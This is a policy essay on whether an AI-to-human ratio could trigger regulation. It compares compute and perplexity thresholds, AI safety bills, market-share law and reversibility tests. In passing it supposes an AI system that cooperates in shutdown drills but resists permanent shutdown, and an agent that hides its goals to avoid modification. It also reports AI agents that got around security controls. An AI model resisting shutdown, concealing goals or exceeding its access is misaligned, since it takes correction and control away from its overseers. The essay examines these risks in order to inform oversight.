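Suppose a national agency uses AI to decide claims for disability benefits, and the legislature wants people to stay responsible for refusals. The middle column of the table gives one possible rule. The last column lists what a trigger based on a global AI-to-human ratio would need.

| Part of the rule | Refusals of disability benefits | Global AI-to-human ratio |
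|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of each quarter's refusals that no official examined for at least five minutes | An agreed unit of influence, and agreed rules for attributing and combining it |
| Who reports | The agency, from its case records | Every government, company and army that uses AI |
| Who checks | The national audit office, which re-examines 500 random files and plants some faulty recommendations | An inspector with access to all of those records |
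| Level | 20% | A level that still leaves people able to recover |
| Action due | Train more officials and have them examine more refusals | Unclear without knowing why the ratio rose |
| Who must act | The head of the agency | A body with authority over AI use everywhere |
| How it ends | The share stays below 15% for two quarters, and officials catch at least 80% of the planted errors | Evidence that people have regained influence, in every domain that matters |

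The trigger level has to allow for delay. If reporting takes one quarter and training takes two, a share that rises by 5 points a quarter will go from 20% to 35% before the new officials start work. A legislature that wanted to keep the share from passing 35% would need to set the trigger at 20% or lower. The action ends at 15% instead of 20% because an agency that hovered around 20% would otherwise start and stop training every few months.

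The audit matters because the agency has an interest in reporting a low figure. If the agency reports 18% and the auditors find 24% in their 500 files, the gap is larger than the margin of error for a sample of that size, which is about 4 points, so the auditors would have good grounds to reject the agency's figure. The planted errors guard against officials who leave a file open for five minutes without reading it.

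Better statistics might eventually fill in the first few entries for a global ratio, but a rise in the ratio still wouldn't show which response was needed. It could rise because companies had installed more chips or because central banks had given AI systems votes on interest rates, and limiting chip sales would do little about the votes. In the benefits agency, the response is clear from what is measured, since a shortage of human review calls for more human reviewers.

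### Ceilings on AI and floors under human participation

The benefits rule caps AI's share. A legislature could instead set a minimum for human participation. If both are percentages of the same total, they are the same rule, because "AI may decide at most 20%" means "people must decide at least 80%". They differ when the minimum applies to every decision of a certain kind, as in "an official must approve each refusal".

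Suppose officials decide 800 claims a week and AI decides 200. The agency then lets AI answer 800 weekly requests to change a payment date, which the agency used to ignore. AI's share of all decisions jumps from 20% to 56%, although officials decide as many claims as before. A 50% ceiling on AI's share would set off an alarm, but a minimum for claims decided by officials would not. The agency could also get back under the ceiling by giving officials more trivial decisions to make. But an official who approves everything could still satisfy the minimum.

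Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions (groups that can settle an outcome if they agree) in high-stakes fields such as democratic governance, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would vary with what each field needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. An electricity operator might let software disconnect a faulty line in milliseconds, since people can reconnect it later, while a country might want only people to certify an election. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could add the composition of coalitions to the AI risks that organisations measure.

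A floor of this kind sets a different limit on AI seats under each voting rule. On a five-seat board, requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition limits AI to two seats (40%) under majority rule, but to three (60%) if proposals need four votes. A single worldwide percentage would be too strict for some boards and too loose for others.

### Limits based on training compute

The closest working precedent is a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The developer may argue that its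 model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers risky.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares this law with similar ones in New York and Illinois. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the same threshold, requiring developers to report such training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so that trigger ended for political reasons before its threshold had been tested much.

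Regulators had good reasons to choose compute. Developers can estimate it before training begins, so duties can apply before the model exists, whereas ability can only be tested afterwards. More compute had also tended to produce more capable models. The AI Act's preamble calls compute one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities and says the threshold is expected to change as algorithms improve. Large training runs are also expensive, so the rule spares small companies. At 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100 chips take about two weeks to reach 10^25 operations and almost five months to reach 10^26.

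The 10^26 threshold no longer captures every frontier model. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes hundreds of AI agents that coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another organisation's infrastructure.

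Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, backslashN (2026) notes in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, so skipping those stages does not explain why these Claude models stayed below the level. A reply points out that "most" means the largest Claude models could have exceeded 10^26. In that case, a law that applies to a developer once it has trained one such model would still cover Anthropic, but duties attached to each large model would not apply to the smaller ones.

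A fixed compute threshold misses more and more capable models because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it fell threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, below even the European threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to bring more Claude models under regulation, and thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. At a threefold yearly improvement, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of efficiency gains.

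Anthropic's disclosure also matters for deciding who should report these figures and who should check them. Developers usually keep them secret, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator relying on outside estimates could have believed that its law covered models it didn't cover.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit ability

One response is to measure what models can do instead of what went into them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. The article included OpenAI's own scores.

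A language model gives a probability to each token that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it did not see in training:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, so a limit on ability is a minimum score.

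Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, a perplexity of about 2. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

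On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

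OpenAI wants to limit AI relative to people, but the limit would apply to AI's ability, not its share of influence. A model just under the limit could run in a hundred million copies and make most of a country's decisions without breaking the rule, while a slightly more capable one would break it even if it never left a sealed computer. Perplexity also scores a single model, so it gives no human figure to divide by.

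The speed of recent progress makes the trigger level hard to set. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, finds that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, the models would have taken more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below the current score, but at the new rate they would take about four months. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that capability measures have not accelerated as much, and that researchers disagree on why.

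### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed shared measures, but listed drawbacks to using loss, another name for log-perplexity, as a limit. The main drawback is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems.

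*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on capability tests. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. The tests used different settings for different models, so small gaps mean little, but the different settings are unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

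Kaplan also worries about how developers would respond. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of the concerns: developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit could then push them towards a less safe way of reaching the same ability.

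A limit on perplexity might leave much of AI progress untouched. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that downloadable models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the result held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once developers had put all their effort into the stages that the limit didn't restrict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the progress in between.

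Comparing perplexity between companies also needs care, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict whole words equally well, with a perplexity of 16 per word. If one splits each word into two tokens and the other splits it into four, the first has a perplexity of 4 per token and the second has a perplexity of 2. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

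Deliberate manipulation is harder to fix. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text with a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, though perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also expect developers to accumulate better algorithms that they aren't allowed to use, and to catch up quickly if the limit were lifted. They still favour a limit under a reasonable third-party judge, because even a temporary delay is useful and developers could improve a flawed standard later.

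Their argument is persuasive if the purpose is to gain time, but much weaker if people would treat every model within the limit as safe, because almost any limit would put o3 and GPT-4o on the same side. Kaplan's alternative would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would verify the results.

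The last of these measures is close to an AI share in a single domain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is led by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures. A rule based on them would still need a threshold, an action to take when it is reached, someone obliged to take that action, and a way to end the action.

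### Bills that would limit the growth of capabilities

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

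The third, the SAFE AI Act, is the only one that directly addresses the pace of development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing models. CAISI could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight, which would set a minimum for human participation in AI research. The bill is still a discussion draft. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

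A draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers bases its trigger on expected harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. Even with exact thresholds, two evaluators could disagree about whether a disaster that hasn't happened would injure 40 people or 60.

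California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, would from April 2027 cap the percentage of computing power that a very large developer may spend on frontier AI research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The cap would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained at least one model with over 10^25 operations. The bill would also make them wait before using a new model to automate their research. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the bill could lead to limits, which the government would adjust over time, on how fast capabilities grow and even on their absolute level. Newsweek describes a federal draft, not yet introduced, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years and could conflict with some of California's proposals.

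SB 27's percentage compares two uses of one company's chips, and experiments led by people count towards it as much as those led by AI. The other laws and bills described here count training operations, require approval or safety standards, or rely on expected harm. None of them uses an AI-to-human ratio as its trigger.

### Market shares in competition law

Competition law has long used market shares as triggers. To calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, competition authorities square each company's percentage share of sales and add the results. Five companies with 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of a market have an index of 2,250. If the two smallest merged, the index would rise by 300, to 2,550.

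The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index there by more than 100 points. This merger would meet both conditions. The companies could still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new competitors can enter the market easily. European Union courts similarly presume that a company with half of a market is dominant, unless circumstances are exceptional. Dominance is legal, so the authorities still have to show that the company abused it. In both systems, crossing the threshold usually leads to closer inquiry rather than an automatic penalty.

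The inquiry has to settle which market the share refers to. The chemical company du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane was less than 20% of all flexible packaging material. In 1956 the US Supreme Court chose the wider market and ruled for du Pont. A trigger based on AI's share of "decisions" would invite the same dispute, because an agency could lower its share by arguing for a broader definition of a decision. Competition authorities can hear evidence on whether customers would switch to waxed paper if cellophane's price rose, but no comparable test yet exists for which decisions to count together.

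## Arguments for and against triggering intervention at a set ratio

An AI-to-human ratio could be a useful trigger without being exact, just as competition authorities use market shares that companies can dispute. It would only have to work better than the alternative of letting whoever is in office decide case by case whether AI has gained too much influence.

### Why fix a level in advance?

Case-by-case judgement works worst when change is slow. Suppose AI's share of a city's planning decisions starts near zero and rises by 4 percentage points a year. Each year's increase would look small, but after 12 years AI would be making almost half the decisions. If a threshold were set at the start, officials would have to compare AI's current share with that threshold instead of with last year's share.

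This is a strong argument for keeping records, but it doesn't show that a trigger is needed. If the city counted the same way each year, it would see the rise whether or not other cities accepted the method. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says the trajectory is the most important thing to watch.

Exceeding a level agreed in advance is also harder to excuse. Once AI makes half of an industry's decisions, many companies will depend on it, and each will have a plausible reason why its case is harmless. A level is easier to agree on before anyone knows whom it will inconvenience. The euro countries agreed in advance to keep budget deficits below 3% of GDP. France and Germany exceeded the limit in 2003, and finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure against them. The limit still had some effect, because the ministers had to suspend the procedure openly and take the criticism.

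Agreeing on a trigger ratio achieves little unless people have already agreed on the counting rules. The ministers agreed on what a deficit was, but if the measure is in dispute, an organisation can attack the number without defending its failure to act. In the earlier example of a company's supply contracts, the same week's work gave AI-to-human ratios from 9% to 333%, depending on how it was counted, so a manager could nearly always find a defensible count below the limit.

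A shared number could also help rivals coordinate. A company that limits its use of AI may lose customers to one that doesn't, but both might accept a limit that applied to both. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries might likewise insist that their adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, because a fully automated enemy would be more dangerous. For example, Americans had as much reason as Russians to want a person checking Soviet missile warnings in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false.

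Rivals don't need a perfect measure to coordinate. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead although it could carry many more. Both sides accepted the rule because they could check it. An earlier treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside, so experts developed a detector to tell the two apart by the neutrons they emitted. No comparable instrument could show an inspector whether an officer would have overruled an AI system. Coordination therefore looks more feasible for things that inspectors can count, such as chips, than for AI's share of decisions.

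### How much time would a warning give?

The time available depends on how fast AI's capacity grows. If human capacity stays fixed, the time AI takes to go from one ratio to another is:

years = ln(later ratio / earlier ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

A 10% share is an AI-to-human ratio of one ninth, and a 50% share is a ratio of one, so AI's capacity has to grow ninefold to get from the first to the second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives two recent growth rates: 4.6-fold a year for the capacity to run agents and 2.6-fold a year for raw computing power. AI's share would rise from 10% to 50% in about 1.4 years at the faster rate and about 2.3 years at the slower one.

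The table starts from a share of 1%.

| Years later | AI share with 4.6-fold growth | AI share with 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 18% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 82% | 32% |

At the faster rate, the share is only 18% after two years, then rises 32 percentage points in each of the next two years. Someone who watched only the share might see little cause for concern until about a year before it reached half.

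Changing the ratio that triggers the alarm makes surprisingly little difference to when it sounds at these rates. The doomsday clock's inventor lowered the trigger from 100% to 50%, which would make the alarm sound about five and a half months earlier at the faster rate and nearly nine months earlier at the slower one.

Measurement errors matter more, since a tenfold error equals about 1.5 years of growth at the faster rate. When analysts report an AI share of 10%, the true share could be 53% if their ratio is ten times too low, or 1% if it is ten times too high. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of workers equivalent to OpenAI's output ran from 400,000 to around 300 million, a factor of 750. That equals about 4.3 years of growth at the faster rate and 6.9 at the slower one. The choice of model adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run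 33 to 171 million frontier agents or billions of efficient ones.

A response also takes time. Suppose a government wants to stop AI's share from passing 50%, and its measures take 18 months to start, as most of those in the SAFE AI Act would. At the faster rate, it would have to set the trigger at a share of about 9%, or at 1% if it also wanted to allow for a measured ratio that was ten times too low. Korinek and colleagues estimated that AI's share of work was already 1.4% in mid-2026. They measured work done and not capacity, but a government that set the trigger at 1% would in practice be deciding to intervene now.

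Trends avoid part of this problem, because the growth rate is unaffected if every estimate is off by the same factor. For example, a government could intervene when the ratio more than tripled in a year. But this rule would trigger intervention if AI's share rose from 0.001% to 0.004% in a year, and wouldn't if it rose slowly to 90% over several decades. The rule also fails if the error changes, which would happen if each agent did more work every year but analysts still counted it as one worker. Growth rates are therefore most useful alongside a range for the current level. A fourfold yearly rise is much more worrying if the true share could already be 20% than if it is almost certainly below 0.1%.

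All these dates are about capacity. AI's share of binding decisions could rise more slowly, because a court or ministry has to decide to use the extra agents. It could also rise faster if many institutions adopted them at once.

### Does any level mark a point of no return?

A threshold is easiest to defend when something changes at that point. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) discusses the *Titanic*, which could probably have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank because the iceberg ruptured five. Engineers could work out that limit from the ship's design. Nobody has identified a mechanism that would make society unable to recover when AI's share of influence reached 50%.

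A threshold of half does matter on a board that decides by simple majority, but even there, copies of one model can dominate with fewer seats. Control of a company can also begin below half. British rules normally require an investor who acquires 30% of a listed company's votes to offer to buy the remaining shares, because a holder of that size can often decide votes when the other shares are spread among many owners. The 30% level reflects experience from many contested company votes, and there is no comparable record for AI's share of all influence.

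Theory doesn't supply a trigger level either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI systems can do and people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap may widen harmlessly if existing safeguards have enough margin, or it may already be unsafe even if it stays constant. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects humanity to lose control at least partly by degrees, but thinks there is effectively a point after which it would have no plausible way back. Mowshowitz doesn't rule out that humanity has already passed that point, in which case any trigger set at a level not yet reached would be too late.

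AI's share can also stay constant while people lose the ability to take decisions back. Suppose AI makes 90% of an electricity company's switching decisions. The company has 100 operators who could run the network by hand, and would need 60 of them to do it. If 15% leave each year and the company doesn't replace them, 61 will remain after three years and 52 after four. The company will then be unable to return to human control, even though AI's share has stayed at 90%.

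People can also take back work they have delegated to AI on a large scale if they still have alternatives. Klarna, a payments company, reported that an AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service later got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna's chief executive committed to hiring people again. Klarna could rehire because plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

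Stopping an AI system doesn't necessarily undo its effects, even if its share of influence was small. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed made their political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed.

### Testing whether people could take decisions back

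A government could therefore base its trigger on reversibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three things that people may keep when they delegate: effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Each suggests a test. For the electricity company, inspectors could ask:

- Can a named person order the software to stop, without needing the software to carry out the order?
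- Can the remaining staff run a randomly chosen part of the network for a day, with no more than a set number of power cuts?
- If the test goes badly, can the regulator make the company change its staffing or its software?

A company that failed the test would have to train more operators or reduce its use of AI until it passed. The pass mark would be based on the task, since engineers know how long a hospital can run on its generators. Setting it wouldn't require a unit of influence or a total for humanity's influence.

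Chin and colleagues suggest a compatible way to introduce AI, in which an organisation gives a system more responsibility in small, reversible steps, as it might promote an employee, and demotes the system if it does worse than whatever it replaced. They also suggest keeping a fallback plan in case the organisation stops using AI entirely.

Reversibility tests can be expensive, and if AI is better than people at a task, a test on real cases may harm someone. Doctors could practise on old scans, but then the hospital would learn less about how they would cope on a busy night. An AI system trying to keep its position might also cooperate in every drill but resist a permanent shutdown.

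Testing organisations separately can also overstate how many could replace their software with people at the same time. Suppose ten banks each need 100 loan officers to replace their software, and 300 former officers are looking for work. Each bank would pass on its own, but only three could switch at once. A regulator would need to test many organisations together, especially those that use the same suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for connecting businesses' software to language models in late 2025.

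A test can show that a country is able to take decisions back from AI, but the country might still choose not to, for fear of falling behind its competitors.

### How an organisation could lower its ratio on paper

Any trigger with serious consequences gives people a reason to change the count. Suppose an insurer decides 1,000 claims a week, 600 of them by AI, and the law sets a limit of 50%. The insurer could get below the limit in several ways without changing how it decides a single claim:

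| What the insurer does | AI decisions | Human decisions | Reported AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Has staff click "approve" on 200 AI decisions | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Relabels half of the AI as ordinary software and leaves it out | 300 | 400 | 43% |
| Moves 400 AI decisions to a foreign subsidiary | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| Splits each human decision into three recorded steps | 600 | 1,200 | 33% |

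At five seconds each, the 200 approvals would take one employee about 17 minutes.

Nominal approval can happen even when nobody is trying to cheat. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a "Tank Day" for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. According to the company's investigation, a generative AI tool produced the slogan. Chin and colleagues report that some of the seven people in a four-stage approval process signed off without opening the attachments, though a count of human signatures would have recorded their approvals as oversight. Someone also reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

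Counts of human decisions are just as easy to inflate. When the American bank Wells Fargo rewarded employees for getting customers to open extra accounts, staff created fake ones. An insurer that rewarded managers for "human decisions" should expect some of those to be faked too.

A regulator could close each of these routes for insurance claims. It could set a minimum review time and plant faulty recommendations to test whether reviewers catch them. It could count every automated decision, whatever the software is called, though this would include simple programs that insurers have used for decades. It could also count claims by where the customer lives, and count each claim once, however many steps it involves.

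These remedies work because a claim is a clear unit with an identifiable customer. Mowshowitz doubts that rules limiting AI's role could survive in the wider economy, where AI systems could use people as fronts and activity could move to countries with looser rules. If most people worked under AI direction, it would also be hard to separate human income from AI income. Inspectors often couldn't tell from the output whether a person or an AI had produced it. In tests that Epoch AI reported in December 2026, US adults identified images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, close to chance.

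Evasion can also change behaviour for the worse. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, describes how a developer could make its prediction scores look worse without weakening its model, at almost no cost. One reason Kaplan worries about a shift to reinforcement learning, according to the article, is that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments at that stage contributed to recent incidents. A limit on AI's share of decisions could also worsen behaviour if it got thousands of employees into the habit of approving things without reading them.

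### Could people be better off with a smaller share?

Matthew Barnett, who has written about AI and economic growth for Epoch AI, questions whether people should try to preserve humanity's share of influence. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people's share of wealth and authority falls but they keep their rights and live alongside AI systems. A large population of AI workers could bring new inventions, economies of scale and more trade, so each person could become much richer even as humanity's share of wealth shrank. Barnett compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when landowning aristocrats lost their dominance as a class but many of them prospered individually by investing in industry.

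Barnett also argues for giving sufficiently capable AI agents some legal freedoms, such as the right to own property and make contracts. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that an AI agent whose goals differ from ours has a practical reason to hide them if people would otherwise shut it down or modify it. If it could pursue its goals legally, it might do better by trading openly. For example, an agent with roughly human abilities that wanted as many paperclips as possible would probably get more by earning money and buying them than by stealing and risking deactivation. Barnett also makes the moral argument that running on chips isn't a good reason to deny freedom to an AI system whose mind is as sophisticated as a person's.

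On this view, a rising AI share could be a sign of successful integration, and an automatic limit might stop trade that was making people richer. The limit could also give AI systems a reason to conceal what they own.

One critic replies that legal rights would only change where conflict arises. An agent allowed to own property could still gain by breaking some other law, and might do so whenever it expected to get away with it. AI systems don't get sick, for instance, so some might benefit from a pandemic. The critic also thinks human laws work partly because most people strongly want to fit in, and that we shouldn't assume AI systems will too. Barnett answers that people with very different preferences usually cooperate, and that most agents would have no reason to harm anyone if the law made trade more rewarding. He accepts that some would still have a reason, and favours extending rights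 cautiously and gradually. His argument is much stronger for agents that the police and courts can still restrain than for agents that could defeat them.

The more general reply is that absolute gains depend on relative power. Barnett himself explored one reason in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), which considers how AI that could do most human work might push pay below what a person needs to live on. People would then have to live on property or public payments, and they would need enough influence to keep governments from taking either away. Among the aristocrats, British landowners mostly kept their property as their power declined, but Russian landowners lost their estates after the 1917 revolution.

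Scarce goods are another reason to consider people's share of income as well as the amount. Suppose people receive 90 of the world's 100 units of income, and the economy then grows until they receive 500 of 10,000. Their income has risen more than fivefold, but their share has fallen from 90% to 5%. If people and AI systems spend the same fraction of their income on land, people will be able to afford only 5% of it. They could be very comfortable if that is enough land to house and feed everyone, but in serious trouble if it isn't.

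Current data can't settle this disagreement. Fortune (2026) reported in September that workers' share of US income had fallen to its lowest on record and profit margins kept reaching new highs, while senior officials predicted that AI would make the country richer. But employers still need those workers, and the workers can vote, so their situation doesn't show what would happen to people whose work nobody needs.

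Some of the disagreement is about values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if people remain alive and prosperous. Barnett would presumably accept such a future if it was peaceful and the AI systems had worthwhile lives. Measuring the ratio cannot settle this disagreement, so anyone who chooses a trigger level is also deciding how much human influence matters.

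### Measuring control over what people care about

Chin and colleagues propose a different target: control, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided those goals wouldn't come about anyway. This definition concerns whether people can still get food, friendship or good government, rather than whether they can direct AI systems.

They list four requirements. For a town that wants safe drinking water, these would be:

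- **Setting goals:** residents can decide how clean the water must be, and can change their minds.
- **A working control loop:** they can detect contamination, choose a response and carry it out.
- **Enough capacity:** they have the equipment and skills to deal with droughts, burst pipes or cyberattacks.
- **Alignment:** the water company, its contractors and its software all work towards clean water, and don't sacrifice it to cut costs.

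AI could make 95% of the water company's decisions while the town met all four requirements. People could also lose control of something important while the ratio of AI to human decisions was zero. For example, if people used AI to flood a court with convincing fake evidence, its judges might no longer be able to reach reliable verdicts, even though AI had decided none of the cases.

The definition also helps describe Barnett's future more precisely. People might have complete control over their food and housing but none over the laws. Chin and colleagues stress that control always depends on who has it and at what level, so their approach wouldn't produce a single number for humanity.

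A measure based on this definition could miss a gradual decline in expectations. Chin and colleagues let the context and the people who set the goals determine what counts as plausible. People who had lost most of their influence might stop seeing large political changes as plausible and score well because they achieved the few modest goals they still attempted. Researchers could guard against this by asking about the same goals every year. These could include replacing a government peacefully and removing AI from the courts, so that the measure also tests reversibility.

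### Automatic limit, review or published indicator

The arguments have different force depending on what follows when the number reaches its level. Governments could use it in three ways:

| | Automatic limit | Trigger for review | Published indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI's share reaches the level | Organisations must stop expanding their use of AI | An authority must investigate and publish its reasons for acting or not | Nobody has to do anything |
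| Accuracy needed | High | Moderate | Low, if the method stays the same |
| Reason to manipulate the count | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Typical failure | It blocks harmless uses or comes too late | The authority finds a problem and does little | People ignore it |

An automatic limit is reasonable where the count is clear and the remedy for a higher count is obvious, as with benefit refusals that no official has examined. An automatic limit on a global ratio would be very hard to justify. The estimates span a 750-fold range, so a government might shut down useful services several years too early or too late, and people who share Barnett's view would object even if the timing were exact.

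A ratio that triggers only a review can tolerate more error than one that triggers intervention, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary investigation. The review could also put the burden of proof on the organisation, as merger law does. For example, if AI's share of an agency's decisions passed 20%, the agency would have to show within three months that its staff could take those decisions back. The result of this reversibility test, rather than the ratio, would determine whether to intervene. An agency could still manipulate its count to avoid a review, so inspectors should test some agencies at random.

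Regulators could also use several levels, each with stricter duties than the last. Chin and colleagues point to the rules for the world's most important banks, which place each bank in one of five categories based on how much damage its failure could do. Banks in higher categories must hold more capital, and regulators keep the top category empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. An AI supplier could face stricter duties as more institutions came to depend on it. Small measurement errors would matter less than with a single limit, because they would usually move a supplier by only one category.

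A published indicator requires the least agreement. The equivalent in arms control is confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* presents these measures as a useful tool while countries are still developing their policies on military AI. Governments could start publishing AI's share of particular kinds of decisions now and correct their methods as they learn more.

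Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do if such measurements revealed a problem. Chin and colleagues' example of the ozone layer suggests that people can sometimes respond without a trigger. Scientists found that the layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. But only a few companies made most of those chemicals, and the industry could develop substitutes. A rise in the share of decisions made by AI could come from millions of organisations, each with good reasons to keep using AI, so an indicator alone would be much less likely to produce a response.
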